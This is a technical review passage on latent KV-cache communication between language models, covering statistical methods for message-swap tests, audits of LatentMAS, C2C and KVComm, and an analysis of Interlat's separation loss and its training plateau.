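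### How much data a conclusion needs

Because every condition uses the same examples, the experimenter should compare results example by example, not just on average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for this paired comparison. Suppose accuracy is 80% with either message, and swapping the message changes 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. The variance of the difference for one example is then 0.10. With separate examples for each condition, it would be 0.32, and the experiment would need more than three times as many examples per condition for the same precision.

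Using several mismatched messages reduces the effect of any one that happens to be unusually helpful or harmful. But four messages tested on one problem are not four independent problems, so their scores need to be averaged before the comparison, as in the audit by Zhang and Emu. Repeated runs on the same problem are not independent problems either. Decoding randomness alone can change the sign of the estimated pairing gain, as it did from one seed to another in seven of the nine ordinary benchmark comparisons by Cheng and colleagues.

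*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. One safeguard it uses is to compare two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists. To apply this to a message channel, the experimenter would run the matched condition twice with different seeds. If the two runs differ by as much as the supposed gain from pairing, the gain is not convincing.

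A pairing gain that is not statistically different from zero does not show that the receiver ignores its messages. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that such a result can also come from too little data. With 100 examples and the variance of 0.10 above, the standard error is 3.2 points. If the observed difference is exactly zero, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −5.2 to +5.2 points. Those data are consistent with a receiver that ignores the content and also with one that gains five points from it.

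To support a claim of "no effect", the experimenter needs an equivalence test, which asks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the common method of two one-sided tests. The experimenter first chooses a margin $\Delta$, then tests whether the true difference could be as low as $-\Delta$ or as high as $+\Delta$. With $\bar d$ for the observed average difference and $\mathrm{SE}$ for its standard error, the test statistics are

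$$t_L=\frac{\bar d+\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}},\qquad t_U=\frac{\bar d-\Delta}{\mathrm{SE}}.$$

The result supports equivalence if $t_L$ is high enough and $t_U$ low enough to reject both possibilities. At the usual 5% level, this requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. A difference that passes this test can still be reliably above zero, which means it is real but too small to matter. If the data can exclude neither zero nor an important effect, the result is inconclusive.

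The number of examples needed rises quickly as the margin shrinks. For paired data with variance $\sigma^2$, the approximation that Lakens gives becomes

$$N=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_{\beta/2})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero, the squared bracket is about 8.56. If the variance is 0.10, the test needs about 340 examples for a margin of 5 points, 1,090 for 2.8 points, and 8,560 for 1 point. MATH-500 has 500 problems, which is enough only for the 5-point margin.

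The choice of margin is a judgement, which Tomek and colleagues advise researchers to state prominently and justify. Cheng and colleagues set theirs at 2.8 points before seeing any results, because LatentMAS's developers had claimed that average gain over text communication. Zhang and Emu used a margin of 1 point. On GSM8K and MATH-500, none of the intervals they plotted for the pairing gain or the self-substitution gap lay entirely within that margin, so their audit does not establish that content or a separate sender made no practical difference on those benchmarks.

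The audit gives only rough estimates because each comparison uses 40 to 100 examples and one to three seeds. On MATH-500, a 10-point gap for Qwen3-8B is a net difference of four problems, with an interval from one to eight. A few intervals may also exclude zero by chance because there are so many comparisons. The audit covers one system with two sizes of one model family. That system's relay is untrained, so the results do not show whether training a channel would lead its receiver to ignore messages.

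## Do current latent communication systems use their messages?

In 2026, three groups of researchers swapped the messages in existing systems to test whether the receivers used them. LatentMAS receivers rely heavily on messages that contain facts they need, but on ordinary benchmarks they gain little from a message's content. The released version of C2C raises a small receiver's accuracy by more than ten points, but a message about a different question works about as well. KVComm passes on a little of its sender's information.

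### How the three systems pass a cache

LatentMAS runs four agents in sequence: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a judger, which writes the answer. Each of the first three reads its prompt and then takes latent steps, feeding its hidden states back in as input instead of writing words. The cache it passes on therefore contains entries for both its prompt and its latent steps.

C2C's projector merges the two models' caches and can connect different models. C2C keeps both language models frozen and trains the projector on OpenHermes 2.5, a large collection of conversations with assistants.

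KVComm sends the cache for only some layers. It ranks layers by how much attention they attract on calibration examples, adjusts the ranking for depth and sends the top 30%. The released code always adds the first layer, so it sends 11 of the 36 layers for Qwen3-8B.

Of these three, only C2C has a component trained by gradient descent, so only C2C could have learned to discard its messages during training.

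### Facts that only the sender has

The clearest evidence comes from the nonsense-string task, which Cheng and colleagues designed so that the receiver could not succeed alone. The sender has a list of facts, which they call a registry, with lines like "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel".

To check the task itself, they also put the facts into the receiver's prompt as text. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs of 500 questions each. In the "irrelevant facts" column, the cache came from a registry that lacked the facts needed to answer the question.

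| System | Receiver | Facts in prompt | Matched | Irrelevant facts | Mismatched | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | Qwen3-4B | 98.7 | 99.7 | 22.7 | 8.9 | 3.7 |
| LatentMAS | Qwen3-8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 24.3 | 11.1 | 1.8 |
| LatentMAS | Qwen3-14B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 22.7 | 13.7 | 9.3 |
| LatentMAS | Mistral-Nemo-12B | 99.9 | 85.1 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| LatentMAS | phi-4 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 23.5 | 12.9 | 0.0 |
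| C2C | Qwen3-8B | 99.8 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 6.0 |
| KVComm | Qwen3-8B | 99.8 | 31.6 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 24.3 |

With LatentMAS, four of the five receivers answered almost every question correctly from the matched cache. Mistral-Nemo was less accurate from the cache than from text, so its relay lost some of the facts. With mismatched caches, accuracy usually fell well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the receiver often answered from the other example's registry.

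The result does not depend on the list format. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the registry as a short paragraph, Qwen3-8B again answered every question correctly with the matched cache and at most 7% with any replacement. The paragraphs still followed a fixed template, so the experiment did not test ordinary documents.

They also gave Qwen3-8B the facts in its prompt along with a cache. It then scored 100% with the matched, irrelevant and mismatched caches, even though the mismatched cache had misled it before. A receiver can therefore depend almost entirely on a message in one situation and answer just as accurately without it in another, with no change to its weights. Because every score was at the maximum, the experiment could not detect smaller effects of the message on the receiver.

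Success on this task does not show that LatentMAS transmits reasoning. The cache includes the sender's prompt, so the receiver may be reading the registry there almost as if it were in its own prompt. LatentMAS has a mode that drops the prompt entries and keeps only the newest latent steps. In that mode, accuracy fell to about 3.5% with both matched and mismatched caches. This is consistent with the receiver getting the facts from the prompt entries, but about four-fifths of the answers were also unreadable, so the mode may instead have disrupted the receiver's ability to answer.

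KVComm's pairing gain was 10.8, 7.2 and 9.0 points in the three runs, so the receiver uses some of the content. But the average of 9 points is about a tenth of LatentMAS's 89 points with the same model. Cheng and colleagues had chosen KVComm's layers using 100 examples of the same task, which should have favoured it. The receiver did no worse with zeros than with a mismatched cache, so the improvement came from the content rather than from having a well-formed cache.

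C2C had no clear pairing gain, with differences of +2.0, +0.6 and −1.8 points in the three runs. Its receiver did not follow mismatched messages either. If it had, it would have scored well below chance, as most receivers did with LatentMAS. Replacing the projector's output with zeros reduced accuracy to 6%, so the projector was connected. On the paragraph version, C2C scored 12.0% with matched messages and 11.3% with mismatched ones, though about half the answers were unreadable.

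### LatentMAS on ordinary benchmarks

Both models see the same question on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge and MedQA (medical exam questions). Cheng and colleagues used 500 questions from each benchmark, one sender and one receiver, and five runs with different random seeds. They also ran five of the nine combinations without a cache.

| Benchmark | Receiver | No message (%) | Matched (%) | Mismatched (%) | Pairing gain, with 90% interval (points) |
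|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 92.36 | 90.76 | 89.24 | +1.52 (1.08 to 1.96) |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 93.04 | 93.68 | 93.68 | 0.00 (−0.98 to 0.98) |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | – | 93.56 | 94.00 | −0.44 (−1.06 to 0.18) |
| GSM8K | Mistral-Nemo-12B | – | 79.20 | 80.32 | −1.12 (−2.55 to 0.31) |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-4B | 95.64 | 88.28 | 88.08 | +0.20 (−1.19 to 1.59) |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-8B | 96.64 | 96.60 | 96.96 | −0.36 (−1.08 to 0.36) |
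| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-14B | – | 96.40 | 96.44 | −0.04 (−0.66 to 0.58) |
| ARC-Challenge | Mistral-Nemo-12B | – | 13.44 | 14.32 | −0.88 (−2.74 to 0.98) |
| MedQA | Qwen3-8B | 64.20 | 75.20 | 74.80 | +0.40 (−1.34 to 2.14) |

All seven Qwen3 results passed an equivalence test with a margin of 2.8 points. Only Qwen3-4B on GSM8K had a detectable pairing gain, and the receiver still did better there with no message. On ARC-Challenge, receiving a message lowered the same model's score by more than seven points, and the drop was almost the same whether or not the message was about the right question.

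Messages raised accuracy substantially only on MedQA. A matched cache raised the receiver's accuracy by 11.0 points over no cache, but a mismatched cache raised it by 10.6. Zeroing the cache lowered accuracy by 14.7 points from the matched level. Most of that drop was the loss of the 11.0-point gain, but the zeros themselves lowered accuracy to 3.7 points below the no-cache level.

Much of the cache's benefit on MedQA probably comes from making more of the receiver's answers readable. Without a cache, 554 of its 2,500 answers were unreadable and counted as wrong, compared with 34 with the matched cache. Among readable answers, accuracy was about 82% without a cache and 76% with one. This comparison does not show that the cache made medical reasoning worse, because the two percentages cover different sets of questions and the receiver may have failed to finish the harder ones. However, the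 11-point overall gain is not good evidence that the cache improved reasoning.

The high scores on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge also limit what these tests can show. Qwen3-8B scored 96.64% on ARC-Challenge by itself, so a perfect message could have added only 3.36 points. A large pairing gain would have required mismatched messages to lower accuracy. MedQA is more informative because the receiver had much more room to improve.

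### How strong is the 2.8-point bound?

The equivalence margin is the average gain over text communication that LatentMAS's developers claimed across nine benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues could not sensibly set a separate margin for each benchmark, because a margin can't be negative and the developers' figures for the combinations they tested ranged from −1.6 to +2.3 points.

The choice is reasonable as a convention, but the developers compared latent messages with text, whereas the pairing gain compares the right latent message with a wrong one. A latent message could produce a result ten points better than a mismatched one and still do no better than text. The intervals are therefore more useful than the margin. All seven Qwen3 intervals fit within a margin of 2.14 points, two fit within 1 point, and none fit within 0.5.

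Those intervals reflect only the randomness in the receiver's answers, since every run used the same questions and swaps. When Cheng and colleagues resampled the questions as well, the intervals for the Qwen3 models widened but stayed within 2.8 points. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, the 95% interval ran from 0.32 to 2.72.

They could not establish equivalence for Mistral-Nemo. Both of its 90% intervals lie inside the margin, but after correction for testing two benchmarks the p-value was 0.067, above the threshold of 0.05. They had fixed this rule in advance and reported the result as "not established". On ARC-Challenge, unreadable answers left Mistral-Nemo's accuracy far below chance in every condition, so its scores there are weak evidence of whether it could use a message.

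The GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions came from the benchmarks' training sets, which the models may have seen before. A receiver that has memorized an answer doesn't need the message. To check for this problem, Cheng and colleagues repeated the GSM8K comparison for Qwen3-8B on 500 official test questions. They got a pairing gain of −0.64 points, and the gain was positive in some of the five runs and negative in others. They did not repeat the comparison for Qwen3-4B.

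The bound also does not cover the tasks on which LatentMAS claims the largest gains. LatentMAS reported a gain of 5.1 points for Qwen3-8B on MBPP+, a programming benchmark, but the benchmark has only 378 problems and the design required 500. Messages might matter more on long programming or mathematics problems than on questions the receiver can nearly always answer.

### Why a smaller audit found a larger effect

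Zhang and Emu estimated a pairing gain of 5.17 points for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, compared with the 1.52 points Cheng and colleagues found. For Qwen3-8B, Zhang and Emu estimated −2.29 points, while Cheng and colleagues found 0.00.

Sample size could explain much of this difference. Zhang and Emu tested the smaller model on 100 questions, so 5.17 points is a net difference of about five questions. They tested the larger model on 60. If the true gain were about 1.5 points, a 100-question test would usually reach statistical significance only by overestimating it. The larger study used five times as many questions for Qwen3-4B and five runs instead of three. Both studies found a gain for that model, and their results differ mainly in how large it is.

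The designs also differed. Zhang and Emu used test questions rather than training questions, and averaged four mismatched messages of similar length for each question instead of using one. Their 2,048-token limit may also have increased the pairing gain, since a confusing message could make the receiver run out of tokens before answering. Neither study varied these choices, so their separate effects are unknown.

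The system gain varies far more between studies than the pairing gain does. In the third audit, Wu and colleagues also tested LatentMAS with Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge. The table compares the three results in percentage points.

| Study | System gain | Pairing gain |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | +4.86 | +0.60 |
| Zhang and Emu | −0.63 | +2.34 |
| Cheng and colleagues | −7.36 | +0.20 |

The same system with the same model therefore appears helpful, neutral or harmful depending on the study. Prompts and decoding settings affect the receiver's score with and without a message, and can greatly change the system gain. None of the studies found that the right message led to a much higher score than a wrong one on this benchmark.

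### C2C's gains with the wrong messages

C2C's released projector, with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as the sender and Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, had a system gain of 12.29 points on MMLU-Redux and a pairing gain of −0.47. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern on two more benchmarks. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, the system gain was 13.40 points and the pairing gain was 0.00. On ARC-Challenge, they were 15.44 and 0.42. The table gives the underlying accuracies in percent.

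| Benchmark | Receiver alone | Sender alone | Matched | Mismatched | Average of five mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 30.63 | 36.36 | 42.92 | 43.39 | 41.23 |
| OpenBookQA | 39.20 | 40.20 | 52.60 | 52.60 | 49.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 39.08 | 39.76 | 54.52 | 54.10 | 52.30 |

On ARC-Challenge, neither model reached 40% alone, but together they scored nearly 55%. The receiver did almost as well when the sender had read an unrelated question (the mismatched column), so the higher score is little evidence that the two models were combining what they know.

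For the last column, Wu and colleagues averaged the projector's output over five mismatched messages, which retained between 93% and 96% of the matched accuracy. Averaging caches probably lowers accuracy a little in itself, because single mismatched messages did better than the average on all three benchmarks. The loss of 1.7 to 3.6 points therefore doesn't measure how much useful content the matched messages carry.

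The projector has about 350 times as many trainable parameters as Draft-KV's interface (1.05 million), and it is more than half the size of the receiver. Training the projector on conversations can therefore improve the receiver much as fine-tuning would, even though the receiver's own weights stay frozen.

Part of the improvement may come from correcting for an unsuitable prompt. In *Think Before You Speak*, a separate study of cache sharing, Khare (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B alone with a shorter prompt containing only the question, the options and the word "Answer". It scored 43.26% on MMLU-Redux, 53.60% on OpenBookQA and 52.65% on ARC-Challenge. These scores are close to those C2C reached with its sender, and far above the receiver's scores in the table. The two studies may differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. Running C2C with the shorter prompt would show how much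 of its gain remains.

### Is the result specific to one projector?

Wu and colleagues trained their own projectors with the developers' recipe to find out whether the released one was unusual. They measured pairing gains on five benchmarks for three checkpoints with the same sender and receiver, and for a projector from Llama-3.2-3B to Qwen2.5-0.5B. Of the 20 confidence intervals, 13 contained zero.

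This is less evidence than 20 separate tests, because 15 of the intervals come from checkpoints of one pair. The last checkpoint's pairing gains also match the released projector's to two decimal places on at least four benchmarks, so it may not be an independent replication. The Llama projector had clear positive gains on three of the five benchmarks. The largest was 2.80 points on OpenBookQA, with an interval from 0.60 to 5.20. Some C2C projectors apparently pass on a little useful content.

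Results for other model pairs support this. When Wu and colleagues trained a projector from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen2.5-0.5B, the receiver scored 57.37% on ARC-Easy with matched messages and 50.59% with mismatched ones, so it was sensitive to their content. But even matched messages lowered its accuracy, which was 63.47% with no message. Across all 35 combinations of model pair and benchmark, C2C's average pairing gain was 1.31 points, and C2C scored below the receiver alone in 29 of them.

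They also tested whether a more accurate sender made the system more accurate. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, they replaced a 0.6-billion-parameter sender with larger ones of up to eight billion. The senders' own accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose by 29.85 points, but the system's accuracy rose by only 3.54. If the receiver had used the additional information available from the larger senders, the system's accuracy should have risen much more.

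However, every system in that comparison scored below the 37.45% that the receiver achieved without a message. C2C's developers had released no projectors for these pairs, so Wu and colleagues trained their own. Their training code seems sound, since it reproduced twelve published C2C results to within 0.44 points. But all twelve used Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver, so the recipe may not suit Qwen2.5-0.5B. The comparison shows that these projectors failed to pass on the better senders' knowledge, but it is weaker evidence about projectors that do improve their receivers.

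### Has C2C learned to ignore its sender?

C2C's training favors a projector that neglects the sender's content. Both models read the same conversation, and C2C sends the sender's states from reading it, before the sender has written an answer. The message therefore contains little that the receiver lacks, apart from whatever the sender computed while reading. It is easier to lower the loss by adapting the receiver to the training data than by using the sender's content.

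The registry test rules out redundancy as the whole explanation, but C2C's developers may not have designed it for this kind of task. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026), which presents a competing adapter, points out that C2C translates individual tokens and needs the sender and receiver to have identical contexts. Their contexts necessarily differ in the registry test, so a projector might fail there even if it could transmit a useful interpretation of a shared question.

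The registry test also used an unusual pair of models for C2C. Cheng and colleagues connected Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B so that all three systems would have the same receiver. C2C's main results use the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and its developers report only one small gain for the larger pair, as a point on a graph. C2C's failure on the registry task therefore does not conflict with its published benchmark results, and Cheng and colleagues do not claim that those results are spurious.

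There is good evidence that C2C's released projector makes little use of the sender's content, but not that training caused it to discard content it could otherwise have passed on. Researchers could test this by training the same projector on examples where the sender has private facts. If it then passed the registry test, the original training would be the likely cause, but if it still failed, the projector's design would be a better explanation. They could also examine the projector's output during ordinary training to see whether information about the sender's input disappears as the receiver improves.

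### What can be said for the systems

Whatever the cause, Qwen3-0.6B does answer more accurately with C2C than with the same prompt and no projector. But if any message works, the sender doesn't need to run on each new question. A developer could instead reuse one stored message or train the receiver directly, and should compare C2C with these alternatives because they take less compute.

The tests of each system were also limited. In the registry experiments, Cheng and colleagues tried one configuration of C2C and one of KVComm, whose code they had to adapt to Qwen3-8B. They tested LatentMAS much more broadly, across five models, but it did not work with every model. With Llama-3.2-3B, a single latent step per agent made the output incoherent, because the system scaled the hidden states down to about 1/83 of their normal size. Cheng and colleagues left that model out of their results because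 they couldn't tell whether the receiver would use the messages if the relay worked.

LatentMAS tested the value of its cache by comparing it with text. The test kept the latent reasoning but replaced the relayed cache with decoded text, cut to the last 128 tokens, and accuracy fell. On GSM8K, this version scored 85.5%, while a system that reasoned and communicated in full text scored 92.3%, so the drop may come from cutting the text short rather than from using text. The experiment also can't show whether the receiver needs the cache from the current question, because it never supplies a cache from another one. LatentMAS could outperform truncated text and still have almost no pairing gain.

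Latent communication can also save time. Without training either model, Khare blended the caches of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by taking a weighted average of their keys and values, then had the smaller model answer. On ARC-Challenge, its first token arrived 12.2 times sooner than when the larger model wrote a hint first. On OpenBookQA, blending raised the smaller model's accuracy from 78.0% to 86.6%, above the larger model's 85.0%.

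That last comparison is too favourable, because Khare chose the best of several weights using the test questions. With the weight that worked best on training questions, the blend scored 84.4%, which is still 6.4 points better than the smaller model alone but no longer better than the larger one.

Khare did not test mismatched caches, but one experiment provides some evidence that the smaller model can use the content of the larger model's cache. When the larger model's cache completely replaced the smaller model's own, the smaller model scored 83.45% on ARC-Challenge, so it must have obtained the question and its options from that cache. This shows that one model can read another's cache without training, at least when the two are closely related. It does not show that the larger model's reasoning produced the gain from blending. To test that, one could blend in a cache from another question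 and see whether the gain disappeared.

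## How does a separation loss push the receiver to use the message?

A separation loss rewards a receiver for giving different outputs when it gets different messages. In Interlat's version, one message is for the current task and the other is for another task. The loss trains the receiver to react to messages, but it doesn't measure whether the reaction is useful, and its push is weakest when the receiver ignores messages completely.

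### How Interlat trains the receiver

Interlat's training examples come from ALFWorld, a text-only simulation of household tasks in which an agent reads descriptions of its surroundings and types commands such as "open" or "heat". Each example has a task description and a worked solution of thoughts and actions. The sender is an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, and its message is the hidden states it produces while writing a plan.

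The adapter is a self-attention layer with eight heads, followed by normalisation and a projection that rescales the vectors. Two special tokens mark the start and end of the adapted message in the receiver's input. The receiver then learns, with teacher forcing, to predict the worked solution.

For each training example, Du and colleagues choose at random what share of the message to keep as hidden states, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The states come first, followed by ordinary embeddings of the plan's remaining tokens. About one example in eleven therefore contains only readable text embeddings, and another one in eleven contains only states. They call this a curriculum, but the odds do not change during training, so the receiver gets both easy and hard messages throughout.

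The training code also uses the receiver's output for a mismatched message. It keeps the prompt and the earlier reference tokens the same but substitutes a message from a different task in the same batch of 16 examples. Du and colleagues chose these messages over random noise because they are coherent and so harder to distinguish from the correct message. A third output, produced when the receiver is given its task with the plan as text, serves as a target.

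The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda_S\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}+\lambda_A\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}.$$

The task loss is the usual cross-entropy with the matched message, the separation loss compares the outputs under the two messages, and the alignment loss compares the matched output with the output under the written plan. Du and colleagues varied the two weights during training. $\lambda_S$ ranged from 0.1 to 2.0 for the seven-billion-parameter receiver and from 0.1 to 0.5 for the half-billion-parameter receiver, and $\lambda_A$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.2 for both.

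### What the loss measures

Let $p_t$ be the receiver's probabilities for the next token at position $t$ with the matched message, and $q_t$ its probabilities with the mismatched one. The separation loss is minus the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between them over the set $S$ of positions that the receiver trains on:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sep}}=-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t\in S}\mathrm{JS}(p_t,q_t).$$

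The divergence averages the distances of the two distributions from their midpoint, $a=(p+q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,a)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,a).$$

Suppose the only possible tokens are "bathroom" and "kitchen", and the mug is in the bathroom. The receiver gives them probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) after the matched message and (0.5, 0.5) after the mismatched one. The midpoint is (0.7, 0.3), so the two distances are

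$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.7}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.3}=0.116,$$

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.3}=0.087.$$

Their average is 0.102 nats. The maximum is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, which requires that the two distributions have no token in common.

The divergence also measures how much one token from the receiver helps someone guess which of two equally likely messages the receiver got. Before seeing the token, the guesser's uncertainty is 0.693 nats. The token reduces that uncertainty by the divergence on average, here to 0.591 nats. For two equally likely messages, the divergence equals the causal influence of communication, so the separation loss trains the receiver on a measure that Lowe and colleagues had proposed for testing receivers.

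The table gives the divergence for several pairs of outputs, along with the task loss for the matched one.

| "Bathroom", matched message | "Bathroom", mismatched message | Divergence (nats) | Task loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.105 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.102 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 0.010 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.368 | 0.105 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.368 | 2.303 |

In the third row, the receiver has become better at answering when it gets the right message. In the fourth, the matched output is no better than in the second, but the mismatched output has moved to (0.1, 0.9), and the divergence is much higher. The last row swaps the two outputs, so the receiver is usually wrong when it gets the right message. The divergence is the same because its formula doesn't contain the correct answer.

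The task loss rules out the last row but not the fourth. Starting from the second row with $\lambda_S=2$, improving the matched output lowers the total of the task and separation losses by 0.278 nats, while making the mismatched output worse lowers it by 0.533. With $\lambda_S=0.1$, the reductions are 0.104 and 0.027, so improving the matched output lowers the total more. For these changes, the two reductions are equal at a weight of about 0.54.

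If the mismatched message describes a flat where the mug is in the kitchen, a receiver that reads messages should be misled by it, so giving "kitchen" a probability of 0.9 may not be a fault. But a receiver that had only learned to avoid the correct answer would get the same reward.

### What the other two losses leave unchecked

Du and colleagues worried that the receiver could exploit the separation loss in a different way, by shifting probability to odd tokens that increase the divergence but don't help with the task. Cross-entropy only partly prevents this because it depends on the probability of the correct token and not on how the receiver divides the rest.

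Suppose the receiver gives "bathroom" a probability of 0.9 and "kitchen" 0.1 after either message. It then changes its output for the matched message by moving the 0.1 from "kitchen" to a token that makes no sense there. The message now affects only which wrong token gets the 0.1, so the divergence rises from zero to 0.069 nats while the task loss stays at 0.105.

The alignment loss penalises this change. At each position, Interlat adds

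$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_t\,\|\,p_t^{\text{plan}}\big)+\alpha\big(1-\cos(\ell_t,\ell_t^{\text{plan}})\big)$$

and averages over positions. Here $p_t^{\text{plan}}$ is the output with the written plan, the two $\ell$ terms are normalised vectors of logits, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first part becomes large when the receiver gives substantial probability to a token that is very unlikely under the plan. If the plan gives the odd token a probability of 0.0001 and "kitchen" 0.0999, the change costs 0.691 nats before weighting.

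Whether that is enough depends on the weights. With $\beta=1$ and $\lambda_A$ at its maximum of 0.2, the penalty is 0.138 nats. At $\lambda_S=2$, the reward for the extra divergence is 0.139, so the two almost cancel, and the cosine part would have to decide the outcome. For the smaller receiver, whose $\lambda_S$ never exceeds 0.5, the reward is at most 0.035.

Alignment also trains the receiver to use the message, and moves its answer toward the one it gives when it reads the written plan. If the written plan changes that answer from the kitchen to the bathroom, the receiver has to get that information from the hidden states to match the target. This works only where the receiver uses the written plan. If it answers from the prompt even when it has the plan as text, it can match the target without using the hidden states.

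Neither the task loss nor the alignment loss constrains the output after a mismatched message. A receiver can exploit this by checking whether the message and the prompt specify the same task. If they do, it ignores the rest of the message and answers from the prompt. If they don't, it writes a token it would otherwise never use. This gives the maximum divergence, 0.693 nats, and leaves the matched output unchanged.

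The receiver can make such a check in Interlat because the mismatched messages come from different tasks. If the prompt is "bring the mug", a message about heating an egg is obviously wrong, whatever either message contains about rooms. If both messages concerned the same request but described flats with the mug in different places, the receiver couldn't tell from the prompt which was right and would have to react to the location itself.

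This shortcut would also make a test based only on the pairing gain misleading. In the four-room example, the receiver would still go to the kitchen and score 70% with either the matched message or no message. With a mismatched message, it would score 0%. The pairing gain would be 70 points and the system gain zero. Changing the location in the sender's message but not the task would expose the shortcut, because the receiver would still go to the kitchen.

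Even a receiver that takes this shortcut has to extract the task from the message. Training would therefore have to make some of the sender's states readable to the receiver, which could help it learn to use other content through the task loss. The separation loss doesn't guarantee that it will, but this learning may be easier than if the receiver could not read the channel at all.

### Why the loss is weakest when the receiver ignores messages

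If two outputs are almost the same, their divergence depends on the square of the difference. Write $\delta_i$ for the difference in the probability of token $i$ and $a_i$ for the midpoint, so that $p_i=a_i+\delta_i/2$ and $q_i=a_i-\delta_i/2$. Expanding the logarithms to second order gives

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)\approx\frac18\sum_i\frac{\delta_i^2}{a_i}.$$

For two tokens with midpoints of 0.5, this simplifies to $d^2/2$, where $d$ is the difference in either token's probability. A difference of 10 percentage points gives about 0.005 nats, and 1 point gives 0.00005. The slope is $d$, so a receiver whose outputs differ by 1 point gets about a tenth of the push it would get at 10 points.

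If a receiver ignores messages, its output is the same whichever message it gets, and the gradient of the separation loss is exactly zero. The loss therefore can't create the first difference in output, but once any difference exists, the loss pushes to increase it. The gradient of the listening loss of Eccles and colleagues doesn't weaken as the difference shrinks, because that loss uses the absolute difference between action probabilities, which has the same slope at 1 percentage point as at 50.

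The squared form also makes it possible to compare the separation loss with the early pressure to reduce $g$, the strength of a noisy channel. That pressure comes from a rise of about $\tfrac12p(1-p)g^2\sigma^2$ in the expected task loss. If the noise is independent for the two messages, the expected divergence between their outputs is

$$\tfrac14\,p(1-p)\,g^2\sigma^2,$$

which is half as large. The separation loss therefore cancels the pressure to reduce $g$ only when $\lambda_S=2$. The top of Interlat's range for its larger receiver happens to be exactly this value. At the smaller receiver's maximum of 0.5, the separation loss offsets only a quarter of the pressure. With a weight above 2, the receiver would gain by reacting to pure noise.

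If the message contains useful information, however, the task loss falls roughly in proportion to the message's effect on the output while that effect is small, not in proportion to its square. The task loss can therefore get the receiver to start using the message, and the separation loss can speed this up once the outputs begin to differ. The separation loss strengthens whatever difference already exists, so it does not itself favour changes in the useful direction.

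### The plateau in Interlat's training

Du and colleagues report that the separation loss stayed near 0.69 for the first 2,200 steps and then fell sharply. They call the drop an "aha" moment, when the receiver began to understand the messages.

The reported values don't fit the formula. As defined, the separation loss is zero when the outputs are the same and −0.693 when they are completely different, so it can never be positive. Du and colleagues identify 0.69 as the maximum Jensen–Shannon divergence and take it to mean that the receiver could not distinguish the messages, but a maximum divergence would mean the opposite. The simplest explanation is that the plot shows $\ln 2-\mathrm{JS}$, which differs from the published formula only by a constant and so would not change training.

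If so, the curve has roughly the shape a squared loss would produce. For illustration, suppose two tokens have midpoints of 0.5, and the difference in their probabilities starts at 0.1 percentage points and doubles every 250 steps. After 1,000 steps, the difference is 1.6 points and the divergence is about 0.0001 nats. After 2,000 steps, the difference is 25.6 points and the divergence is 0.033 nats, and 250 steps later they reach 51.2 points and 0.138 nats. The receiver changes at a steady relative rate throughout, but the plot looks flat for most of that time and then drops, so the sudden drop does not require a sudden change in how the receiver uses the message.

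This explanation is an inference, and several other things could have contributed. A small separation gradient can be outweighed by larger ones from the task loss, even though Interlat's optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients. Du and colleagues also changed $\lambda_S$ during training, and an increase in the weight could have helped end the plateau. The adapter may simply have taken that long to produce readable messages.

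Repeated examples may also have mattered. ALFWorld has 3,119 training tasks. If each task supplied one example and each step used one batch of 16, the receiver had gone through the data about eleven times by step 2,200. By then it could have memorised many of the worked solutions, in which case the task loss would have done less to teach it to read the messages. The separation loss might then have been the main thing still pushing it to read them.

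The text embeddings complicate the explanation because a pretrained receiver should be able to read them from the start. On many examples, its outputs should already differ between the right plan and a wrong message, which should move it away from the point where the separation gradient vanishes. The plateau may have occurred because the text embeddings also passed through the untrained adapter and became unreadable, or because the message affected too few tokens to show up in the average.

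Under the second possibility, a receiver could use the message perfectly at the one position where it matters and still appear to be on the plateau. If only one token in 50 depends on the message, even completely different outputs at that token give an average divergence of just 0.014 nats. On a plot of $\ln 2-\mathrm{JS}$, the curve would be at 0.679, which is hard to distinguish from the starting value.

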